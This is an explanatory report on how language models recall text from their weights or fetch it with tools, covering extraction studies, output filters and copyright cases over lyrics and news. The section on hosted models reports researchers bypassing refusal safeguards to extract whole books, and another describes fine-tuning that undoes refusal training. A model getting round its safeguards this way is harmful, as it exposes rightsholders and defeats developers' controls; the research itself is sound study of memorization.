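# Recalled or fetched: overseeing what a language model remembers and what its tools bring in

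## How a language model recalls and how it fetches

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until it has an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such models, and most can also search the web, open files and operate other software. The information in their answers can therefore come from two places. One is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which hold whatever the model can produce without outside help. The other is the context, the text the model processes when it answers, including the user's question, the earlier conversation, and anything a search has brought back.

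A language model recalls information when it produces it from its weights, without consulting an outside source. Fetching means using a tool, such as web search, to bring information into the context at the time of use. A recalled answer and a fetched one can look the same on the screen. But keeping a model from recalling a copyrighted song, a private address or instructions for growing a dangerous virus is a different problem from keeping it from fetching them, because the material is stored in different places and different people control it.

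### From training text to weights

Training starts with a very large collection of text, much of it copied from public websites by programs called crawlers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. When the model gives the true next token a low probability, the training procedure shifts the model's weights slightly so that the token would get a higher probability next time. After an enormous number of these shifts, the developer can set the text aside and keep only the weights.

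Most of the shifts add up to general patterns, such as grammar or the usual shape of a business letter. But a passage that appears word for word on hundreds of websites pushes the weights the same way each time, until its opening words make every following word nearly certain. Memorization is this storage of specific training text or facts in the weights, beyond general patterns. Getting a model to output such text is called extraction. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on what makes models memorize text. Larger models memorize more, and models retain text from late in training better than text from early in training. Repetition also has a large effect. In one experiment they cite, models trained on data with the duplicates left in produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on data with the duplicates removed.

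The weights that a language model uses to recall a song also help to produce everything else it writes. The song has no marked place in them, so an engineer cannot look it up and delete it like a row in a database.

### From a tool call to the context

Once training ends, a model's weights don't take in new information. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a user asking who the president is today, which a model without tools will struggle to answer if its training data stop too early. A model with a search tool can look up the answer immediately.

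A model calls a tool by writing text that gives the tool's name and an input for it, in a format that the developer has trained it to use. Software outside the model recognises the format, runs the tool and puts the result into the context, and the model continues from there. The weights don't change, so the fetched text is gone when the conversation ends, unless the system has saved it in an agent memory, a store outside the weights for notes that the model can read back later.

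In the simplest arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for documents, places them in the model's context, and has the model write the answer from them. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading the results until it has an answer.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's guide for programmers who build on Claude, shows one full turn of this loop. A user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model says it will search, then calls the tool with the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return a Wikipedia page with its address, title and date of last update. The model then gives the answer, April 30, 1916, with a citation that quotes up to 150 characters of the page. Simple questions take one to three searches, and comparisons can take ten or more. The full sequence of calls,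 results and final answer is called the agent's trajectory.

The example is slightly odd because, according to the same guide, Claude searches for current or changing matters and answers questions about established facts directly. The birth date of a famous man who died in 2001 is an established fact, so the model could very probably have recalled it. Whether a model recalls or searches depends on its training, the wording of the question, and the instructions of the deployer, which is the company that builds a product on a developer's model.

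### One request for lyrics, two paths

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), gives the wording of the requests. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT what the lyrics of a song were, naming only the title, and then asked for the chorus and the first and second verses. In some of the tests, they used custom agents with online search switched off.

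*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that ChatGPT reproduced some song lyrics exactly and others with slight changes. The context held a question and some instructions but no lyrics, and neither side claimed that ChatGPT had looked the songs up. When a model recalls lyrics, the title makes the first line likely, the first line makes the second likely, and each word the model produces joins the context and influences the next. OpenAI argued that its models hold only relationships and patterns between words, not copies. The court disagreed, and an appeal is pending.

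With search switched on, the model can fetch the lyrics instead of recalling them. It writes a query with the song's title, a search service returns pages, and the text of a lyrics site enters the context. The model then copies the text, summarises it or declines the request. This would work equally well if OpenAI had never trained on the song.

The people who can step in differ from one stage to the next:

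| Stage | Developer | Deployer | Website | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: collecting text | Inspects, records and drops documents | – | Asks crawlers to stay away | – |
| Recall: training | Changes the weights | – | – | – |
| Recall: producing the words | Inspects token probabilities | Inspects them if the developer returns them | – | – |
| Fetch: query | Records it | Switches search off, caps it, records queries | – | Switches search off in some products |
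| Fetch: page request | Blocks sites | Allows or blocks sites | Refuses the visit, changes or deletes the page | – |
| Fetch: result in the context | Inspects and records the text | Records address and title | – | Checks the cited page |
| Both: answer | Filters it | Filters and records it | – | Reads it, deletes the chat |

A website can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out. OpenAI treats a ban on its crawler GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should stay out of training. When a user's question sends ChatGPT to a page, however, a different program, ChatGPT-User, makes the visit, and OpenAI states that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person started it. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that follow robots.txt until December 9, 2025.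 A site can still set its server to block ChatGPT-User. Neither measure does much to protect a songwriter whose lyrics also appear on many fan pages run by other people.

The deployer sees only part of what a model fetches. Anthropic returns the page text in encrypted form, so the deployer's records show which page came back and the short quotation in the citation, but not all the text the model received. Recall leaves even less of a record. The closest thing to one is the list of token probabilities, which OpenAI's API can return. Researchers can use these probabilities to judge whether an output contains memorized text, as LG München I noted.

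Even a recorded fetch does not prove that the answer came from the page. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) examined cases where a tool's result contradicted the model's memory. GPT-4o, by now an old model, relied on the tool 41.7% of the time and on its memory 41.9%. Several smaller models almost never followed the tool. GEMA's lawyers used a cleaner method, removing the tool to see what the model could still produce.

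### How much each path can hold

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalling facts and fetching them differ in capacity. Each fact in the paper consists of a name, an attribute and a value (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany).

The limit on recall follows from counting. Take a model with P weights of b bits each. It can have at most 2^(bP) different settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. A model design that can learn any database of N people therefore needs at least as many settings as there are possible databases. Taking logarithms gives

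P ≥ (N / b) × (sum, over the attributes, of log₂ of the number of possible values).

In the experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which together hold about 31 bits. Earlier measurements suggest that models store around two bits per weight in practice, so each person takes about 16 weights, or four per fact, and the number of weights needed grows in proportion to the number of people.

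The fetching model has much less to do. It must recognise which attribute the question is about, start a database query for that attribute, copy the name from the question into the query, and copy the returned value into the answer. None of this gets harder as the database grows. Houliston and colleagues constructed a transformer, the standard design for language models, that does this with at most eight layers. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not on the number of people.

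That proof establishes that such a model exists, but not that training would find it, so the researchers trained small models from scratch, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that answered at least 95% of questions correctly. For models that had to recall, the required size grew by roughly eight weights per fact. For models with a database tool, it grew until there were about 1,000 facts, then stopped growing. With fewer facts, the tool-trained models had memorized their database, and on a new one they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more, they had learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen. When the researchers made facts predictable from one another, for instance by giving relatives the same address, recall needed fewer weights.

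They also taught up to 50,000 of these invented facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Storing the facts in the weights made the models worse at an unrelated test of picking the most plausible end to a sentence, and the small models' performance dropped most. Teaching the query format did almost no damage and took fewer than 20 training steps, but every answer the model later fetches needs an extra call.

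How many bits a weight holds is less settled. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room left for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the raw number of weights, because structured knowledge crowds those facts out. Better training does not obviously help. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), it can free space that grammar and reasoning used to take up, but the facts themselves do not shrink.

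All of this limits the total a model can store, which reveals very little about whether it has stored any one item. A song text of 2,000 characters takes up 16,000 bits uncompressed. At two bits per weight, that is 8,000 weights, or a millionth of a model with 8 billion. The theorem is a good reason to give models a search tool, but it doesn't protect songwriters, because a model can stay within the limit and still memorize a particular song. Fetching has no such limit, and this matters more for oversight, since a model with web search can deliver whatever the search service can find, including material the developer deliberately left out of training.

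### Five controls and where they act

Data filtering removes chosen documents before training, so the model's weights are never trained on them. Only the developer can do this.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove or suppress specific knowledge in a finished model. It also changes the weights, so it requires access to them. OpenAI told LG München I that current research offered no way to unlearn a particular text, but many unlearning researchers would dispute that.

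An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it, either by comparing it with a list of protected texts or by using a classifier, a second model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. Recalled and fetched text both pass through the filter, so a filter that looks for a song's words will find them whether they came from the model's weights or from a web page.

A tool permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, on which tools the model may call, with what data and with whose approval. For example, Anthropic lets deployers list allowed or blocked sites and cap the number of searches. Instructing the model to search less is not a tool permission, because the model can ignore the instruction.

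A tool log records each tool call and its result. It prevents nothing by itself, but someone can use it to reconstruct the trajectory afterwards. How complete the log is depends on settings. In one mode of Anthropic's search tool, for example, code written by the model filters the results before they reach the context, and the deployer can leave the raw results out of the response.

Tools also let a model act, which recall alone does not. A model without tools can write an email, an order or an insulting post, but nothing happens until a person uses the text. If the same model has a mail account, a payment card or a login, its tool call can send the email, place the order or publish the post. This happens before there is a final answer for an output filter to check, and neither deleting the conversation nor changing the model's weights will undo it. Even a search sends the query to an outside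 service, along with any private details the model has put in it. To prevent a harmful action, overseers have to withhold the tool or have a person approve each call before it runs.

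## Books and song lyrics reproduced from model weights

To test whether a model has memorized a particular song or novel that was probably in its training data, researchers give it the beginning of the text, let it continue, and compare the result with the original. If a long enough stretch matches and the model had no search tool, the words must have come from the weights.

### Extraction as a probability

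The software that runs a language model normally draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives, so the model may complete a passage correctly on one attempt and drift away from it on the next. Older extraction tests made one attempt per passage and recorded whether it succeeded. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used a newer method, probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely a model is to produce the exact passage on a single attempt.

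The calculation is a multiplication. For each of the k tokens in a passage, the model gives a probability that depends on everything before it, and the probability of the whole passage is the product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Products like this shrink quickly as a passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, which is very high when it has 32,000 tokens to choose from, it will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers tested several models on the sentence about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 30B, an early model from Meta with 30 billion weights, had a 35% probability of completing it exactly, or almost 98% per token. The model has learned that particular sentence, since chance would not produce a probability that high.

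Repeated attempts improve the odds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Around 300 attempts bring it to 95%. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which for the *Gatsby* sentence is about three with Llama 1 30B and more than 62 with Microsoft's Phi 4. The formula assumes that each attempt is an independent random draw. If the user turns the randomness off, as some services allow, the model takes the most probable token every time, so further attempts produce the same text.

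If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing a passage, a single user is unlikely to get it, but a company that answers 10,000 such requests will almost certainly have output it at least once. However, each p applies to a particular prompt, usually the exact words that come before the passage in the book, and few people type those. Cooper and colleagues warn that needing thousands of attempts to extract a passage is no evidence that an ordinary user would ever see it.

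### Some books almost whole, most hardly at all

Cooper and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 50 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta documented as training data for its first Llama models. For each book, the researchers computed how much of the text a model would reproduce in 50-token pieces with at least a given probability.

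The share of text that can be extracted varies greatly from book to book. With Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was extractable with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, only 0.38% of the text was extractable from the same model, even at the 1% threshold.

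*Sandman Slim* is much closer to the normal case. Most models had memorized little of most books, so the average across the collection is small, and AI companies rely on such averages when they call memorization a rare bug. But authors can't use an average to judge the risk to a particular book. Kadrey would rightly conclude from it that the risk to *Sandman Slim* is low, but J. K. Rowling would be wrong to conclude the same about *Harry Potter*.

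Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but reached only 25% at the 1% threshold, so model size alone doesn't explain the *Harry Potter* result. Meta trained the newer model on far more text, which probably included more copies of the book and more quotations from it, and repetition is a known cause of memorization. Nobody outside Meta can confirm this explanation without the training data.

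The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first line of the first chapter and generated nearly the entire book from it. They used beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and follows the one with the highest overall probability, so that one poorly chosen token doesn't throw off the rest of the text. Beam search requires control over how the software chooses tokens, which people who download a model have but customers of a hosted model usually don't.

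### Four hosted models

Hosted models run on the developer's servers, behind safeguards the developer has added. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract whole books from these models too. They ran their experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all of which are now several generations old.

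The researchers gave each model only the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not at first, so the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

Scoring the output was difficult because a model can skip a paragraph, change a word or repeat itself, so the researchers devised a measure called near-verbatim recall. A program finds the runs of words that the book and the output share, in the same order. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the number of words in the book. The measure is strict, since an isolated 90-word passage adds nothing to the score even if it matches the book exactly.

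For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching run (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and did not try to find the maximum for any of them, so they warn against using the table to rank the models. GPT-4.1's figure, which makes it look the safest, reflects its refusal to continue more than what its weights contain. It produced about 3,200 words and then refused at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again from later chapters, they extracted more memorized text.

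*Harry Potter* was again an extreme case. The researchers tried thirteen books but reported scores for twelve, because no model began reproducing *The Duchess War*, a historical romance. Most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. Claude, however, returned more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States. Grok returned only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words.

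As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue it. This is consistent with the text of the other books coming from the weights rather than from the models' general skill at imitating novels.

The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025. When they checked again in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Their figures describe models that the companies have since replaced, so they are not estimates for current ones. But they show that a memorized book can remain in the weights despite refusals and filters, and that a determined user can still extract it.

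### A disputed result on fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on a small set of examples. This changes the weights and can undo some of the training that makes a model refuse. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on one author's books, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. They reported that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

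In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this figure is invalid. By Cooper's account, Liu and colleagues cut each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each one. The fine-tuned model then turned each summary back into prose in the author's style 100 times. For a book of 300 excerpts, this produces 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. Every run of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book counted as memorized.

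Five words are too few to rule out coincidence. Cooper's invented example is "two cups on the table", which any competent model might write in a kitchen scene. Researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries in the prompts also often contained phrases from the book, which could give away part of the answer. Liu and colleagues removed overlaps of five words or more but left shorter ones in place. They also ran no control on books that the models could not have seen.

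Cooper co-wrote both of the book studies described above and so has a stake in which measure prevails. But the control is clearly missing, and anyone with the budget could supply it by running the same procedure on a novel published after the models were trained. Without it, no one can tell how much of the 85–90% is memory rather than imitation.

After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues also found unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. The longest match before fine-tuning was 26 words. Cooper also considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could bring out large amounts of memorized text, and cites earlier work that used it to extract *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. Training a model to refuse therefore does not remove what it has memorized, and a developer who sells fine-tuning needs another control besides refusal training.

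### What a text-matching filter can catch

The obvious candidate for preventing this is a filter that checks the model's output against protected texts. In a simple design, the developer stores a short numerical fingerprint of every overlapping run of, say, 15 words in each protected text. While the model writes, the filter computes the fingerprint of the latest 15 words and looks it up. If it finds a match, it stops the answer or makes the model try again. The developer can add a new song within minutes of a complaint, without changing the weights.

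Gemini 2.5 Pro had a check of this general kind. In early runs, Ahmed and colleagues sometimes received an empty answer with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material, but they eventually recovered three quarters of *Harry Potter*.

The main weakness of exact matching is that it misses near-copies. If a model changes one word in every 15, 93% of the text still matches the original, but the two share no unbroken run of 15 words, so the filter finds nothing. Models make such changes without being asked. When ChatGPT reproduced the chorus of the children's song "Es schneit", it repeated the chorus three times and spelled one word "gehn", then "gehen", then "geh'n". An exact filter treats these as different strings, although a person would recognize the same chorus each time.

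A developer can loosen the filter, for example by ignoring punctuation and allowing gaps, as near-verbatim recall does. But a looser filter also catches more legitimate text, such as quotations in a review or a hymn that is out of copyright. The law doesn't use a word count either. LG München I held that four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's song "Männer", 15 words in all, were creative enough for protection. A filter that looks for runs of 50 tokens would miss them, while one that blocks every 15-word match would interrupt a lot of ordinary writing.

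None of this helps once the weights have been downloaded, because the filter is a separate program that runs after the model, and a person who runs Llama 3.1 on a private computer can leave it out. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore control what it recalls only before release.

### What the Munich court decided

Even a perfect filter leaves the memorized text in the weights. The main question in GEMA's case against OpenAI over nine song lyrics was whether that matters legally.

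GEMA first had to rule out the web as the source of the lyrics. LG München I recorded that the chatbot had not searched the web in any of the tests, including those that the lawyers ran without their custom agents. The answers also suggest that ChatGPT did not fetch the lyrics, because it gave the chorus of "Es schneit" correctly but made up the verses, and a lyrics page would have contained both.

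OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on all nine texts. It argued that GEMA had provoked the answers, partly by telling the agents they were experts who knew every lyric ever written. To show what a user can provoke, OpenAI's lawyers gave the chatbot a riddle of 13 small questions, including ones that asked for another word for "without breath" and the result of six times six. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs, "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". A model that had never been trained on either song could probably have solved most of the riddle. The court found that the comparison helped GEMA, whose lawyers had asked only simple questions that named the song.

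The court then had to decide whether a memorized text is a copy. In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or with the help of equipment. An MP3 file qualifies, although it discards part of the sound. The court compared the way a model spreads a song over its weights to the way some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. Nobody has to identify the weights that hold "Atemlos", because it is enough that the model can output the song. The court added that a text would count as a copy even if extracting it took special knowledge or full access to the weights.

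OpenAI also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns and trends. The court accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not a copy that stays in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis. It concluded that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works.

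The weakest step in this reasoning is the court's finding that the model had taken over the lyrics completely. For four of the nine songs, the answers it examined contained only a correct chorus, a verse or a few lines, surrounded by invented text. GEMA argued that the model held the full text and that the random choice of tokens introduced the errors. That may be right, but a model can also memorize a famous chorus without memorizing the verses. Token probabilities for the missing verses could have helped settle this. The weakness matters less than it might seem, since German law protects parts of a work as well as the whole.

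The same court ruled on music in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose model generates songs from short descriptions. Its order, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to store five musical works and the chorus of a sixth in a model as parameters or other data structures. Suno must also pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). The ruling goes further than the one against OpenAI because it also covers training in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court considered the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without consent, and found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions.

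### London, and the appeals

In November 2025, the same month as the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images v Stability AI. It held that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image-generating model, was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs that Getty licenses.

The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of this one. It probably is on the legal principle, but the evidence in the two countries also differed. The Munich court had lyrics that OpenAI admitted using and that ChatGPT wrote out on request. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Getty, in the London case, got its trademark to appear by imitating the exact structure of its own picture captions. A model can easily learn a trademark that appears on a great many pictures, and the trademark's presence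 in an output does not show that the model holds any one photograph. A British court would face a harder question if it had evidence like the *Harry Potter* extraction.

OpenAI appealed the Munich judgment in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer the question to the European Court of Justice. The lower court saw no need for a referral and pointed to *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case already before the European court that concerns a chatbot's use of press articles.

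### Complying when nobody can delete the text

The Munich order against OpenAI has two main prohibitions. OpenAI must not reproduce the lyrics in its models, and it must not reproduce them or make them available in its chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. A good output filter could satisfy the second prohibition but not the first, because the copy in the weights exists even if nobody asks for the song.

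OpenAI considered unlearning impossible, so it warned the court that it might have to shut down its service in Germany. The court was not persuaded, and said OpenAI could buy a licence or train a new model, which by the company's own account takes six months. GEMA had sent its formal warning in November 2024, a year before the judgment, so OpenAI had already had enough time, and the court allowed no transition period. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, expects developers to combine several measures, including licences or retraining for future models and filters that block reproductions.

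Training a new model solves the problem only if the lyrics are filtered out of its training data. The words of a popular song appear on fan pages, in forum posts and in guitar tabs, often with small mistakes, so a filter that removes only exact matches will miss many copies. Removing duplicates would help, and GEMA suggested it in court, but no method guarantees that a model won't memorize a particular chorus.

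Unlearning would be cheaper than retraining if it worked. But under the Munich standard, a text remains a copy as long as an expert with full access to the weights can recover it, so suppressing a song would not be enough.

A licence looks like the easiest way for OpenAI to comply, which makes the case more about payment than about these nine songs. No company will retrain a large model every time a songwriter complains, but one may well pay a collecting society that represents most songwriters in the country. OpenAI accused GEMA of suing to get licence fees. The court saw nothing improper in that, since a collecting society's job includes both obtaining licence fees and stopping unlicensed use.

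### Is memorization copying?

Haviv and colleagues think that the Munich court and much of the technical literature have confused encoding information about a work with being a copy of it. They agree that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but they don't think this makes the model a copy, because copyright law has looked less at whether information is present than at whether someone can retrieve it. An encrypted file to which nobody has the key can contain all the information in a book and yet arguably not be a copy of it. Somebody with enough skill and prior knowledge may be able to reconstruct a deleted file from a hard drive, but that drive is different from one that still stores the file.

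On this account, extraction experiments resemble the reconstruction of the deleted file, because the researcher knows what to look for and supplies part of it. Cooper and colleagues, for example, extracted sentences from *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with sentences from the book. Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role in choosing the prompt and starting the process. They would have courts and auditors examine the outputs that people actually receive rather than the weights.

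This argument works well for passages that a model produces once in a thousand attempts after a long, exact prompt. It works badly for *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B, because the researchers supplied only the opening line of a book of roughly 80,000 words. If the weights are like an encrypted file, that line is the password. The argument also fits the GEMA tests poorly, because the lawyers needed little more than the title.

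Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, take a position between Haviv's and the Munich court's. They expect American courts to ask how a model behaves in practice, and to find that it contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. They predict this outcome but call it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses in the article that he has represented AI companies, including Stability AI and Meta, in several copyright cases, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

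The test is hard to apply to intermediate cases. Researchers extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only by evading its safeguards and spending $120. If that is not straightforward, then whether the model contains a copy depends on its safeguards, and the same weights could be lawful on the developer's server and infringing after a leak. The Munich court avoids this result by ignoring how difficult extraction is, but under its approach a developer can infringe through text that no ordinary user could ever extract.

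Haviv and colleagues argue more convincingly that infringement does not require memorized text. American law protects a novel's characters and plot as well as its sentences. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, the model wrote its own version of the opening, in which Ser Waymar Royce faces the Others in the snow. The output scored zero for near-verbatim recall. A text-matching filter would have passed it, but a court might still find that it borrows too much.

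No American court has yet decided whether a model can be a copy of what it has memorized. The US Copyright Office says it can, though Lemley and Cooper note that the office cites no case in support. The answer would immediately affect open-weight models, because everyone who downloads the weights also copies whatever they contain, even if nobody ever prompts the model to output it. People have been downloading Llama 3.1 since 2024, and an order against Meta would not remove the weights from their machines.

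## News articles fetched to answer a question

A model that finished training last year can't have this morning's newspaper article in its weights, so a chatbot that quotes the article has fetched it. News is therefore a good place to study copying through a tool, and courts in New York and Luxembourg both have cases about such copying.

### Cohere's model with search on and off

Fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Forbes, The Guardian and The Atlantic, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025, according to *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025). The case is Advance Local Media v. Cohere. Cohere sells a family of language models named Command, which it advertises to businesses partly as a way to get the latest news.

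The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* summarises the publishers' allegations. They say that with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on, Command draws on outside sources, including the publishers' own sites, and its answers contain verbatim copies, long excerpts or "substitutive summaries", which are close and detailed enough to replace the article. With RAG off, they say, Command often invents an article when a user asks for a particular one, and puts the publisher's name on it.

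The weights are the same with and without the tool, so the difference must come from the tool. If Command could recite the articles from its weights, it would not have to make them up. GEMA's lawyers ran the same comparison in their case against OpenAI and got the opposite result, since ChatGPT still produced song lyrics when it could not search.

The comparison is limited because it rests on allegations that no court has tested, and because the model often, but not always, invented articles. A different prompt might also make the model reproduce a memorized passage. The publishers say that Cohere also trained on their articles, partly through Common Crawl, a free collection of web text. That may well be true, and it would be consistent with the rest of their account, since models memorize very little of most texts they train on.

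If the publishers are right, removing their articles from Cohere's training data would not stop the copying, because Command would still fetch them. Switching RAG off would stop it, but Command would then give users more invented articles. The publishers also sued over those under trademark law, because readers may believe a fabricated story under a newspaper's name is real.

### What the New York judge decided

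On November 13, 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss the claims about summaries, trademarks, and its liability for what users do. At this stage, an American judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The request did not cover the claims about training or verbatim copies.

Cohere argued that Command's summaries restate an article's facts in new sentences. McMahon agreed that nobody owns the facts, but American copyright protects the original elements in how a publisher presents them. The publishers had attached 75 examples, of which 50 contained verbatim copying and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. Some outputs copied several whole paragraphs. Loeb & Loeb note that McMahon also declined to name an amount of copying below which a claim must fail.

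*Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, suggests that Cohere may have meant its request to cover only the summaries that copy no wording. The judge did not read it that way. Since all 75 examples included some copied wording, her ruling gives little guidance on the harder case of a summary that repeats all of an article's facts in new sentences.

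McMahon also let the publishers argue that Cohere is liable for infringement by its users. In her view, it is enough that Cohere knew or had reason to know of the infringement. The publishers point to the copyright notices on their articles, their robots.txt instructions for Cohere's crawlers, and their letters demanding that Cohere stop. Cohere objected that the examples came from the publishers' investigators, who had to breach its terms of service to get them. The judge did not consider this objection relevant yet. ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicts that it will matter much more once the court weighs evidence, because a copy that only a skilled investigator can obtain is weak evidence that ordinary users receive copies.

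A similar dispute is further along in the same court, where several news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In filings of September 2026, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or fewer than one in 800,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both counts could be correct, since OpenAI's covers the chatbot's output and the publishers' covers the articles that went into OpenAI's systems. A count of verbatim copies also misses close summaries, which are half of the publishers' complaint in the Cohere case.

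McMahon has not decided whether Cohere infringed anything. Both sides have until December 18, 2026, to ask for summary judgment, a decision on the evidence without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026).

### A singer's dolphins

The European case began with a much smaller publisher. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, among them balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertising. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes what happened next. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the article. The answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres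 long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who feared for the environment. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

Like Company sued Google in Budapest over this and other answers from June 2023 to May 2024. It relied on a newer right that Article 15(1) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives to press publishers, rather than on copyright in its articles. Publishers can use this right to forbid internet services from reproducing their publications for online use or making them available to the public. The right does not cover "individual words or very short extracts", but Like Company argues that Gemini goes beyond these, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot* (2025).

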